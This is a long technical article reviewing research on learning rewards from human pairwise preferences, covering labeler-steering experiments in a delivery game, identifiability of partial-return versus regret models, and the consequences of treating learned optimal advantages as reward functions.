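In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return, labelled "score". Another saw each clip's regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the two amounts needed to calculate it. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but both groups' choices moved much closer to those predicted by the formula behind the number they saw.

The researchers present this as a proof of concept. Calculating the numbers requires the true rewards, and anyone who had those wouldn't need labelers.

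When the computer modelled choices with the formula that a group had been steered towards, it also learned near-optimal rewards more often from that group's choices than from the control group's. The exception was partial return with the largest amount of data, where the two groups' choices did equally well.

But the groups labelled different mixes of pairs. As in the original study, the researchers collected extra pairs to help partial return. These made up about 46% of the data from the group that saw partial return, 41% from the group that saw regret, and only 21% from the control group. So part of the improvement for partial return may have come from the mix of pairs rather than from how people judged them.

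### Training people to use a formula

In the training experiment, every group labelled the same 500 pairs, which avoided this problem. Each group had ten people, recruited through Prolific, another website for paid studies, and each person labelled 50 pairs.

People in the partial return group learned to calculate a clip's "score so far". Those in the regret group learned to calculate its "biggest possible final score", the money earned in the clip plus the most the van could still earn afterwards. When two clips start in the same state and outcomes aren't random, ranking them by this score is the same as ranking them by regret. Both groups then practised on example pairs and received feedback on whether each choice was correct and why. They were also taught not to use the other group's score. The partial return group, for instance, learned not to choose a path just because the van looked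 likely to earn more later. In the main task, the on-screen question was which path had the higher score of the type they had learned.

Both groups followed their formula about 75% of the time. This was a large increase over the control group's 54% for partial return, but a smaller one over its 69% for regret.

Training people to follow a formula did not always improve the learned rewards. The computer learned near-optimal rewards more often from people trained to follow regret than from the control group. Partial return training did not improve the rewards learned with partial return, even though people followed that formula much more closely.

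Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues again blame the unidentified constant. To imitate ordinary data collection, they had mostly used clips of random moves, and only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a clip that ended early. To test this explanation, they added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the destination early and the other didn't end, and had a program label them by partial return. With those pairs added, learning with partial return produced near-optimal rewards more often from every group's data. They conclude that the lack of such pairs was at least part of the problem. Evidently, close agreement between labelers and a formula isn't enough when the formula can't determine the rewards.

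More surprisingly, with larger amounts of data, an algorithm that assumed partial return learned better from the choices of the regret-trained group than from those of people trained in partial return. The researchers suspect that it had learned an optimal advantage, which can guide an agent well without being the reward function, but they leave this for later work.

Each formula predicted the choices of the group trained to follow it better than those of the other groups. The training may simply have taught people the rules of the game better, and the number of people removed for failing the checks gives this explanation some support: 9 of 19 in both the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. The researchers answer that better knowledge of the rewards should make a group's choices easier to predict under both formulas.

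The groups were also very small, with ten people each. The significance tests compare hundreds of individual choices, but one or two unusual people can affect 50 or 100 of them.

### Taking the training to a new game

Training people with correct answers has the same drawback as showing them the numbers, because someone has to know the rewards to mark the answers. One way around this is to train people on a game with known rewards and then collect their choices in the task that matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a spaceship game that had different rewards. For example, each step had a reward of −5, or −15 in an asteroid field.

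Partial return training carried over to the new game, but regret training did not. The researchers think people were tired after learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game. In a survey, the regret group found it harder to concentrate than the partial return group (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to do the calculation they had learned (4.6 against 6.0 on a scale of ability). Both differences were significant, and neither had appeared in the first training experiment.

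The researchers also note that untrained people's choices were already close to regret, which left less room to improve. This seems right, since regret's 73% accuracy in the control group was not far below what regret training had achieved in the delivery game. They also write that untrained people conformed to regret more closely than trained people conformed to partial return. That may be true of the loss, but not of the accuracy, which was 73% for regret in the control group and 86% for partial return after training.

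Both kinds of training led to better learned rewards in the new game. The regret result is puzzling because the training had not made people's choices more consistent with the regret formula. It may be chance, since each group had only ten people. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, which would be less tiring than calculating it, but they haven't tried this.

### Asking a different question

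Rewording the question is the cheapest method. Participants without formula training needed about half as long for the study, and the researchers paid them half as much. The researchers asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage choices based on partial return, and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage choices based on regret. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" Each group had nine people after the researchers removed 33 of the 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

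The question about immediate outcomes moved people towards partial return, but much less than training had. The question about decision-making made no significant difference. The computer learned near-optimal rewards more often from the choices of people asked either question than from the control group's choices, although the researchers judged this by comparing curves and not with a statistical test.

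People asked about immediate outcomes still seemed to consider the change in state value. This is probably the best available evidence on the effect of Christiano and colleagues' instructions. Telling labelers to judge only what they see may well bring their choices closer to what partial return predicts, but it's unlikely to stop them from thinking about what comes next.

The last experiment added the tunnels with random exits, so that regret and the change in expected return predicted different choices. The regret group answered the same question about decision-making as before, and a group meant to follow the change in expected return answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Each group had ten people.

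Neither question made people's choices significantly more consistent with its intended formula. The question about which path to start with unintentionally made them significantly more consistent with regret. Learned rewards improved for the change in expected return. For regret, they were better with more data and no better or worse with less.

With so many comparisons and so few people, the unintended effect could easily be due to chance. In the control group, the change in expected return predicted 67.8% of choices and regret predicted 65.9%, which is far too close to tell whether these people were judging decisions or outcomes.

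### Measuring preferences or manufacturing them

One objection to teaching people how to choose is that researchers are then producing the preferences they say they are measuring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change how a person uses their underlying reward function to choose between clips, not the reward function itself, so that the choices fit the computer's interpretation of them. In Knox's example of the household service that misreads a nod, this is like telling parents how the service will interpret a nod, without trying to change what they want for their child.

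This reply is convincing in the delivery game. People wanted the van to earn money under fixed rules, and the training changed neither the goal nor the rules. A labeler can know that one path has earned more so far and that another will earn more in the end, and can honestly answer a question about either total.

The reply is weaker where people have no settled reward function. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that annotators often answer without holding a genuine opinion, or construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context. They say this is common for the value judgments that matter most for AI alignment. If an annotator forms an opinion about a delicate question only when asked to compare two answers, the wording of the request may help create that opinion, and there is no earlier reward function for the training to leave unchanged.

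Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept part of this. They compare human judgments in RLHF to survey answers, which depend on how one asks, and cite research by Lauren Treiman and others in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system. The crash video in Dandekar and colleagues' driving study had a similar effect, though a small one. So an interface may influence people even if it isn't designed to, and choosing that influence deliberately could be better than leaving it to accident.

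In a survey after the delivery experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. This suggests that people trained in partial return often chose a path that they didn't think was better.

This is harmless as long as the computer treats the answer as a statement about the score so far. But a stored label usually records only which clip the labeler chose. If another developer later reads these labels as a record of the behaviour people want, the training will have added preferences the labelers never had.

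## What unlimited comparisons can and cannot determine

Even if training made every labeler follow the same formula in every choice, their choices could still contain too little information to show what the agent should do. This may have happened in the delivery game. People trained to use the partial return formula followed it closely, but a computer that used the same formula learned no better from them than from untrained people.

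Identifiability is a test of a preference model that sets aside how people really choose. The test assumes a labeler who follows the model exactly and compares every possible pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely many times. A computer given the model then fits a reward function and a discount factor to the choices. Knox and colleagues call the model identifiable if the fitted reward function and discount factor always have the same optimal policies as the true ones, whatever the task and the segment length.

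The test concerns only optimal policies because an engineer often doesn't need the exact rewards. In the two-cell corridor, a reward of −2 per step would work as well as −1, since the agent should walk right in both cases.

### Regret singles out the best decisions

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model passes this test. The proof assumes that labelers prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time, and split evenly when the regrets are equal. It doesn't require the logistic curve, so it also covers labelers who never make a mistake.

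1. With unlimited data, the fitted function reproduces the probability of every choice. The true reward function does this, and no function can reach a lower loss.
2. The true and fitted reward functions therefore rank all segments in the same order, from least regret to most.
3. Regret is zero if every decision in a segment is optimal, and positive otherwise. So the segments at the top of the ranking are exactly those made up of optimal decisions.
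4. These segments contain every optimal action in every state. A policy is optimal if it takes only such actions, so the two reward functions have the same optimal policies.

With one-step segments in the corridor, "right from A" and "right from B" tie for first and beat every other segment, which is enough information for the agent to act optimally. Partial return doesn't identify optimal actions this way, because the highest sum in a task could be any number and the segment with that sum may contain a bad decision.

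The theorem doesn't guarantee that the true rewards can be recovered. If the corridor's rewards were its optimal advantages (0, −1, 0 and −2) instead of −1 per step, each segment's regret would be unchanged, so no number of regret-based choices could distinguish the two reward functions.

### A win of 11 or a win of 9

To show that partial return can fail, Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can play safe, for a reward of 0, or gamble. The gamble is equally likely to win a fixed amount or lose 10. The table compares wins of 11 and 9 for labelers who never make mistakes.

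| Reward for a win | Average result of the gamble | Best action | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | Gamble | Win, safe, loss | Win and loss tie, then safe |
| 9 | −0.5 | Play safe | Win, safe, loss | Safe, then win and loss tie |

Labelers who add up rewards give the same answers in both rows, although the best action differs, so a computer cannot determine from those answers whether the agent should gamble. Labelers who judge by regret give different answers in the two rows, but in the first row they oddly prefer losing 10 to having played safe.

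Economists would say that the partial return labels reveal only an ordinal utility, which ranks the outcomes. Decisions under risk require a cardinal utility, which also measures how far apart the outcomes are in value.

The same failure can occur when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly, with a penalty of 10, or by a two-step detour. The detour is better if the penalty for each of its steps is 4, but the direct exit is better if it is 6. In both cases, a labeler who sees one step at a time prefers a detour step to the direct exit. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any fixed segment length by making the detour one step longer than the segments.

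### Why mistakes can help

Labelers who make mistakes can reveal the size of the gap between two scores, which perfect labelers can't. In the logistic formula, the rate of mistakes depends on this gap, so a computer can calculate the gap from the rate. Labelers who follow the formula will prefer playing safe to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. With unlimited data, the computer can measure this rate and learn whether to gamble.

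With real data, measuring a large gap in reward between two options would take tens of thousands of labels for that pair alone. Smaller gaps are easier to measure because people make more mistakes when comparing the options.

Knox and colleagues tested the effect of noisy preference labels in simulated grids that included gambles, using 3,000 comparisons per grid. When a win gave a reward of 100 and a loss gave −1,000, learning from partial return failed in all ten grids with perfect labels and succeeded in all ten with noisy ones. Noise isn't a reliable fix, though, because it didn't help when a win gave 1,000 and a loss gave −50.

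They also object in principle to relying on noise. The noise is supposed to represent human error, and they call an algorithm's dependence on errors with one exact mathematical form "an undesirable crutch". This seems fair, because if people's mistakes come from boredom or a slip of the finger, the error rate is a poor guide to the size of the gap between the options. Still, perfectly consistent labelers are rare, so the failure with perfect labels matters mainly because it shows how much the learned reward depends on the logistic curve.

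### A constant that no choice reveals

Noise doesn't help identify the constant shift that caused the trouble in the delivery game. Adding the same number to every step's reward doesn't change the difference in total reward between two equally long segments, so the probability of each choice, including a mistaken one, stays the same. In a variable-horizon task, where episodes can end after different numbers of steps, the added constant can reverse the agent's best plan. In the corridor, adding 2 to every step's reward turns −1 into +1, so the agent does best by staying away from the goal and collecting rewards forever.

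Labelers who judge by regret do choose differently when the reward for each step changes from −1 to +1. With a discount factor of 0.9, they prefer stepping right from B to stepping left with probability 0.85 if the reward is −1. If it is +1, they prefer stepping left more than 99.9% of the time, because reaching the goal forfeits all future rewards.

Researchers who assume partial return have usually fixed the constant by some technical method. They have set the average reward to zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, limited the range of the network's output, or penalised large parameters. Knox and colleagues complain that the papers don't discuss what these methods assume about the labeler's goals. Frye and Feige avoid the problem by training a policy directly on the labeler's choices, so they have no reward function to shift.

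The early-ending segments in the delivery study work because the reward after an episode ends is known to be zero, which fixes one value of the reward function. Knox and colleagues admit that this uses knowledge the labels don't contain. The same unknown constant also matters if an engineer mistakes a learned advantage for a reward.

### What one step hides about the future

Comparisons can also leave the discount factor undetermined. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the episode, or get nothing now and 3 one step later. Waiting is worth 2.7 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent should wait, but only 0.6 with a discount factor of 0.2, so it should take the 1.

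In a one-step segment, the only reward arrives immediately, so the formula for partial return doesn't discount it. Labelers who follow that formula prefer "take" to "wait" 73% of the time, however much they care about the future. Even if the computer recovers all three rewards perfectly from these comparisons, it can't determine what the agent should do, because that also depends on how much the labelers care about the future.

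Labelers who judge by regret prefer waiting 85% of the time with the higher discount factor, and prefer taking 60% of the time with the lower one. Longer segments would also help if labelers judge by partial return, because a two-step segment in which the agent waits and then collects scores 3γ, where γ is the discount factor. Otherwise, Knox and colleagues note, somebody has to supply the discount factor along with the labels. This matters somewhat in practice because fine-tuning for language models usually treats a whole answer as one step.

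### Comparing a step with nothing

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach a much more favourable result for partial return. They ask which changes to a reward function would leave a given kind of data unchanged. For noisy choices between segments, they find that the only such changes are to the rewards of steps that cannot occur in the task, so the choices determine the reward for every step that can.

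Their proof compares a single step with a segment of length zero, which contains one state and no action and so has a sum of 0. If P is the probability that a labeler prefers the step, and β measures how consistent the labeler is, then the reward for the step is

$$r = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

With β = 1, a labeler prefers the step to an empty segment 27% of the time if the step's reward is −1, and 73% of the time if it is +1. The constant can now be determined from the labeler's choices, because adding it changes the score of the step but not that of the empty segment.

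The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Knox and colleagues compare segments of equal length, allow for labelers without noise and treat the discount factor as unknown. Skalse and colleagues allow any mixture of lengths, assume logistic noise for this result and treat the discount factor as known. They stress that the result depends on very flexible comparisons, the exact form of the noise and infinite data. It is hard to say how a person would judge an empty clip, although a clip that ends early serves a similar purpose.

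Skalse and colleagues also find that comparisons of partial return can fail to determine the rewards when the choices contain no noise. In some tasks, the choices would stay the same under any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfect ones, which may not be enough to find the best policy when chance affects the outcome.

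Labelers can also provide the missing information by comparing lotteries. A labeler who adds up rewards and never makes mistakes could still say whether a coin toss between winning 11 and losing 10 is better than a certain 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that such choices determine the rewards up to their scale and some changes that never affect the optimal policies. Knox and colleagues describe this switch to lotteries as how the earlier paper deals with the problem, but only one of that paper's theorems uses lotteries.

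### Which formula reveals more

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites Knox and colleagues for the view that regret has more desirable identifiability properties than partial return. That is true for finding the optimal policies for one task, but partial return can be better for learning the rewards themselves.

With logistic noise and unlimited data, regret-based choices reveal the optimal advantage of every action. But Skalse and colleagues prove that even if we know these advantages exactly, we cannot detect two kinds of change to the rewards.

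One is potential shaping. It assigns a number to every state, then adds to each step's reward the new state's number (times the discount factor) minus the old state's number. It can turn the corridor's −1 per step into the column of advantages. Andrew Ng and others showed in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal.

The other change moves reward among an action's possible outcomes without altering the average. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal odds. Rewards of 5 and 5 have the same average as rewards of 110 and −100, so the action has the same advantage either way. The difference matters only if someone uses the learned rewards in another building, where the action always leads to the first room.

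Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, this ambiguity allows its average learned reward in the new environment to be any number. The theorem assumes that rewards may depend on the state an action leads to. Noisy choices based on partial return would avoid the problem in their setting because they determine the reward for each outcome separately.

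### A hundred simulated delivery tasks

Because real data is limited, Knox and colleagues also compared the two formulas using between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. They generated 100 variants of the delivery game with random maps and rewards. Within each variant, the same action in the same situation always had the same effect. A program labelled pairs of random three-step segments using one of the formulas, then learned rewards from those labels using the same formula. The table shows how many of the 100 variants ended in near-optimal driving.

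| Comparisons | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Regret did better than partial return at every training set size, and the difference in scores was statistically significant at all but the smallest, with or without noise in the labels. Many of the maps must have been easy, since three comparisons were enough for about half of them. Partial return also did quite well once it had a few hundred comparisons.

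These data included segments that end early, which help determine the unknown constant. When the researchers left these segments out, partial return did worse and regret did about the same.

Longer segments also narrowed the gap. In 30 of these tasks, the researchers varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps. With noiseless labels, partial return improved a lot as the segments grew, and at 20 steps it did about as well as regret, sometimes slightly better. We would expect this from the detour example, because a long segment can show the whole detour.

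The labelers were programs that followed each formula exactly, so the experiment measures how useful the choices would be if people reliably did the same.

### When no set of scores fits

Everything so far assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each segment has a score and the gap between two scores determines how often one segment is preferred to the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines when recorded comparisons fit this model.

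They require that the odds of one answer beating another equal the first answer's score divided by the second's. The odds then multiply along a chain of comparisons. If answer A beats B four times as often as it loses, and B beats C four times as often as it loses, then A must beat C sixteen times as often as it loses, or 94% of the time. If A instead beats C only half the time, no set of scores can reproduce the data.

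Drawing the winning and losing answers to each question independently, from two separate pools, produces data that fit. An answer's score is then the logarithm of its frequency among the winners divided by its frequency among the losers, so an answer three times as common among the winners scores ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that whenever scores fit, some pair of independent pools would produce the same choice probabilities.

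A developer could create such pools by sampling "good" answers from one language model and "bad" answers from another. The Bradley–Terry model would fit these data perfectly, even though no one had compared any answers. A good fit is therefore not evidence that labelers have a reward function in mind. It also doesn't support partial return over regret, since both formulas give every segment a score. The model is more likely to fit badly when someone produces the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two answers are then not independent.

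Pukdee and colleagues show that when no scores fit, the computer, given unlimited data, returns the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the pairs in the data, so pairs that labelers compare often count for more.

The result therefore depends on which pairs labelers are asked to compare. In the example with A, B and C, A actually beats C 50% of the time. The best-fitting scores imply 70% if labelers compare all three pairs equally often, and 94% if they never compare A with C.

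More data can't remove the error that arises when no set of scores fits the choice probabilities exactly. In an experiment with 16 artificial items, Pukdee and colleagues distorted the choice probabilities so that no scores could fit them exactly, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores moved towards those best-fitting scores, as predicted. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 10 to 7 percentage points, compared with a fall from 7 to 3 without the distortion.

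### From infinite data to 1,812 labels

Identifiability requires every pair of segments to appear infinitely often. The participants in the delivery study labelled only 1,245 different pairs, most of them once or twice, which is too few labels to estimate an error rate for each pair. The computer could still learn from them because its reward function had only six weights, so a choice about one road gave it information about all the others.

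Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that help when data is limited. One is large gaps between the true scores, because a moderate error then doesn't reverse the order of two answers. The other is comparisons that link the answers well. If labelers never compare an answer from one group with an answer from another, the data can't determine which group is better.

They checked this on real data by fitting simple reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and testing them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself was right 82% of the time. A model trained on a dataset called SHP came next, with 78%. Its score gaps were the smallest of the four, but its comparisons had the best links to the test questions. Models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety reached 74% and 75%. (Another reward model supplied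 the correct answers for the test, so these figures measure agreement with that model.)

Identifiability also assumes that labelers follow the formula exactly. The regret theorem does not rule out learning the wrong policy from a chess beginner who consistently misjudges the best move, because consistent choices can indicate a wrong policy as clearly as a right one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this gap between assumed and real labelers as a limitation of their theorems and leave it to later work.

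In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much regret labelers' departures from an ideal model of choice must add in one setting. "Regret" here means an agent's total shortfall during training, not a measure labelers use to judge segments. In each of K episodes, M labelers compare the agent's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. The ideal labeler chooses based on each trajectory's total reward, and each real labeler's choice probabilities may differ from the ideal by at most ω in total over all episodes.

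Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm's shortfall is at least about the larger of √(K/M) and ω, ignoring constant factors. With 10,000 episodes (K) and four labelers (M), √(K/M) is 50, so if ω is 80, the lower bound is about 80. Hiring twelve more labelers would reduce √(K/M) to 25, but the lower bound would stay at about 80. The paper's algorithm comes close to this bound, while a simpler one that treats every label as unbiased can have a shortfall of about 8,000.

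## What happens when a learned advantage is used as a reward

Labelers can also follow one formula exactly while the engineer assumes a different one. If Knox and colleagues are right about people, this happens routinely, because engineers assume partial return while labelers judge by regret. In a paper released in 2023 and published in 2024, Knox and colleagues examine how much harm this mismatch does. They find that the exact optimal advantage makes an excellent reward function, and that the harm comes from errors in the learned approximation of it.

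### The same code under two assumptions

Both accounts add up a score for each step and put the sum into the same logistic formula, so the same code learns rewards or advantages depending on how the labelers choose. What differs is what the engineer does next. In the standard procedure, the engineer treats the scores as rewards and trains a policy to maximise their total. An engineer who thinks that the scores are advantages can skip the training. The agent simply takes the action with the highest score in its current state, which researchers call acting greedily. (The regret algorithm from 2022 does neither, because it looks for a reward function whose advantages would explain the choices.)

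In the two-cell corridor, a greedy agent compares the two scores in its current cell, while an agent trained in the standard way tries to maximize its total score over the episode. If the scores are the exact advantages, both agents walk straight to the goal.

### Why exact advantages keep the best policies

Knox and colleagues prove that the two agents always agree if the highest reward available in every state is 0, because the optimal policies are then exactly those that always take an action with the highest immediate reward.

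1. No reward is above 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0 from any state.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of 0. An agent that always takes such an action collects exactly 0, so every state value is 0.
3. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. That state is worth 0, so the value of the action is just its reward.
4. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest value, which are now the actions with the highest reward.

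Optimal advantages meet the condition by definition, because the best action in any state has an advantage of 0. The actions with an advantage of 0 are also the best under the true rewards, so an agent trained on the exact advantages has the same optimal policies as one trained on the true rewards.

The discount factor drops out in step 3 because it multiplies zero. An engineer who trains on exact advantages can therefore choose any discount factor, since the labelers have already taken the future into account.

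*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to agents that also earn a bonus for varied behaviour. Such an agent has the same optimal policy whether it trains on the true rewards or on the advantages calculated from them.

### A reward with the planning already done

The result also follows from older work on reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to speed up learning. Added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour, as when a simulated cyclist, rewarded for progress towards a goal, learned to ride in circles and collect the reward forever. Potential shaping assigns a number, the potential, to every state and adds the change in potential to each step's reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this method avoids such failures, and that any other kind of added reward can change the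 optimal policy in some tasks.

As the potential, they suggested the optimal state value. In the corridor, this gives:

| Step | Reward | Value of new state | Value of old state | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| A, left into the wall | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| B, right to the goal | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B, left | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

The last column contains the optimal advantages. (If outcomes depend on chance, the shaped reward varies with the outcome, and the advantage is its average.)

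This potential is usually of little practical use, because calculating it requires the solution to the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls the idea circular for this reason. But labelers who judge by regret avoid this problem, because they have already worked out which decisions are good, and their choices convey that information. If they judged by partial return, the agent would have to work out which decisions are good.

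Knox and colleagues call the resulting reward "highly shaped" because an agent can act well using the immediate reward alone. Training a policy on it can only reproduce what an agent would do from the start by always choosing the action with the highest immediate reward.

Calling a learned advantage a reward function hardly matters as long as the task stays the same and the scores are exact. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that are penalized for departing from a reference policy. For these agents, all reward functions with the same optimal policy, including the advantage, differ only by potential shaping.

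### Adding 1.5 to every score

The learned scores are never exact, and the usual data can't show whether every step's score is off by the same constant. Suppose the computer learns the corridor's advantages with 1.5 added to each.

| Step | Exact advantage | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0 | 1.5 |
| A, left into the wall | −1 | 0.5 |
| B, right to the goal | 0 | 1.5 |
| B, left | −2 | −0.5 |

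An agent that walks straight from A to the goal collects 3 points. If it first bumps into the wall a hundred times, it collects 53. It can gain unlimited points this way, so an agent trained on these scores never leaves A. A greedy agent still reaches the goal, because moving toward it scores 1.5, which is higher than the alternative's 0.5 in cell A and −0.5 in cell B.

A shift of less than 1 would have done no harm here, because each bump would still have had a negative reward. In potential shaping, the terms added around a loop cancel when the agent returns to its starting point. Without discounting or randomness, the exact advantages around a loop therefore add up to its true rewards, which are −1 for bumping into the wall and −2 for going from A to B and back. Tasks with a small penalty for wasting time are the most exposed. If the corridor's true penalty were only 0.01 per step, for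 example, any shift above 0.01 would trap the agent.

A negative shift does no harm in the corridor, where it only gives the agent another reason to hurry, but it can do serious harm when the agent ought to keep going. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced, and the episode ends when the pole falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, balancing forever has a value of 100. Dropping the pole gives a last reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, so its advantage is −99. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too low, balancing forever gives a discounted total of −150, while dropping the pole gives −100.5. A robot trained to maximize that total drops the pole immediately, but a greedy robot, which picks the action with the highest score at each step, keeps balancing because −1.5 is higher than −100.5.

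### Showing what happens after the end

The constant becomes detectable if clips can continue past the end of an episode. To allow this, the engineer treats a finished episode as continuing forever, with nothing happening and every step scoring 0, and includes some of those steps in the data. The delivery study used a related method, pairing clips that ended at different times, to help partial return.

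Suppose one three-step clip from the corridor shows the agent stepping right from B to the goal and then waiting for two steps. Another shows it stepping right from A, then right from B, and waiting for one step. Neither clip contains a bad decision, so labelers who judge by regret choose each one half the time. If the learned score for a good step is x, the clips have totals of x and 2x, which are equal only if x is 0. If the scores for good steps were 1.5 too high, the model would predict that people choose the second clip 82% of the time instead of half the time.

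Knox and colleagues tested this in 30 randomly generated versions of the delivery game. A program labelled three-step clips by regret, without mistakes, and the computer learned a separate score for every action in every state. One dataset included clips that ran past the end of an episode. For the other, the researchers replaced any clip that ended early.

Including the extra steps greatly improved agents trained on the scores as rewards, and the improvement was statistically significant for every amount of data except the smallest, 300 comparisons. It made almost no difference to greedy agents. Results with noisy labels were similar. The extra steps also moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, especially with more data, but it never reached 0. The remaining difference can still matter in a task with a small safety margin.

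A more direct correction is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state. In 90 tiny grids, agents trained on these corrected scores performed exactly as well as greedy ones, as the theorem implies. But Knox and colleagues advise against using the correction in practice. An engineer who is sure that people judge by regret can just let the agent act greedily, and if the engineer is wrong, the correction could ruin a good reward function. If the learned scores were the corridor's true rewards of −1 per step, the correction would turn them all into 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

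### Loops that pay

Even when the highest scores are near 0, agents trained on the scores sometimes perform differently from greedy ones. To predict when this happens, Knox and colleagues looked at loops, which are segments that begin and end in the same state. If the learned scores in some loop add up to more than 0, a trained agent can repeat it forever and will avoid ending the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode, because its total score would fall without limit if it continued forever. A loop with a positive total should therefore hurt the trained agent's performance in tasks that it ought to finish, and the lack of one should hurt its performance in tasks that it ought to continue.

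They tested this in 90 grids of three to ten cells. In 60 of them the best policy was to end the episode, and in the other 30 it was to carry on forever. For each grid they used 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, clips of one or two steps, and labels with or without noise, which makes 1,080 runs. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the difference went the way the hypothesis predicted, and in the remaining two both agents were near-optimal anyway. (The paper's table of predictions has the two methods the other way round from its explanation, which is presumably a slip.)

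The 73 out of 75 result is less impressive than it sounds, because the prediction follows almost directly from the arithmetic of endless loops. The 1,005 runs in which the mistake made no difference are probably more informative. But these grids were so small that an agent had few ways to go wrong, and the proportion of such runs could be very different in a large task.

The hypothesis is also hard to use to predict problems in advance. It requires checking the total of every loop, which is feasible with ten cells but not with a walking robot. Knox and colleagues also haven't worked out what makes the best loop's total positive or negative, so they describe the resulting bias towards or against ending an episode as arbitrary.

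Such a bias can easily go unnoticed when an algorithm is tested on only one task, because the bias may happen to suit that task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate behaviour, includes a task with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes looks excellent in the second version and terrible in the first.

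### Learning faster, or not having to learn

Shaping is meant to speed up learning, and using a learned advantage as the reward does speed it up. Knox and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of each action's value. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus the highest estimate in the new state.

Suppose all estimates in the corridor start at 0 and each new estimate completely replaces the old one. With the true rewards, trying both actions once from A gives each an estimate of −1, so the agent can't tell them apart. It has to learn about B first and then return to A. With the advantages as rewards, the same two tries give 0 for going right and −1 for going left, which are already the final values.

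*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that adding potential-based shaping has the same effect as setting the learner's initial Q-values from the potential. If the potential is the optimal state value, the agent starts with the optimal value of every state.

In 100 grids, agents learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards, whether the advantages were exact or estimated from 100,000 comparisons. But greedy agents beat all of them, because they performed well from the first step while the others had to practise. All these differences were significant (p < 0.00003). The practice is wasted in this setting, and outside a simulator it could involve robots making mistakes in the real world.

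Hejna and colleagues ran a larger-scale test with a simulated robot arm on tasks such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. A program labelled pairs of clips by estimated regret. One method, P-IQL, fitted scores to these labels as if they were rewards, then used those scores and stored data to train a policy, so it used a learned advantage as a reward. The other, their own contrastive preference learning (CPL), fitted a policy directly to the labels.

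When the robot received exact positions and each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better than the earlier methods, including P-IQL, on five of six tasks. With camera images and equally sparse comparisons, CPL and P-IQL were about level on most tasks. Training from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with P-IQL, partly because P-IQL trains several networks and CPL trains only one. The supposed mistake of using an advantage as a reward therefore reduced performance somewhat and required a fair amount of extra computing, but it still produced robots that could do the tasks.

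Hejna and colleagues also tested the methods using 100 or 500 real human preferences on each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL had the higher average score on three, while P-IQL led on the fourth, 72 to 48. They suspect that the labels in the fourth came from one person following rules planned in advance, which might not resemble regret. In all these experiments, the two methods differ in more than how they interpret the learned scores, so the gaps don't measure the effect of the misinterpretation alone.

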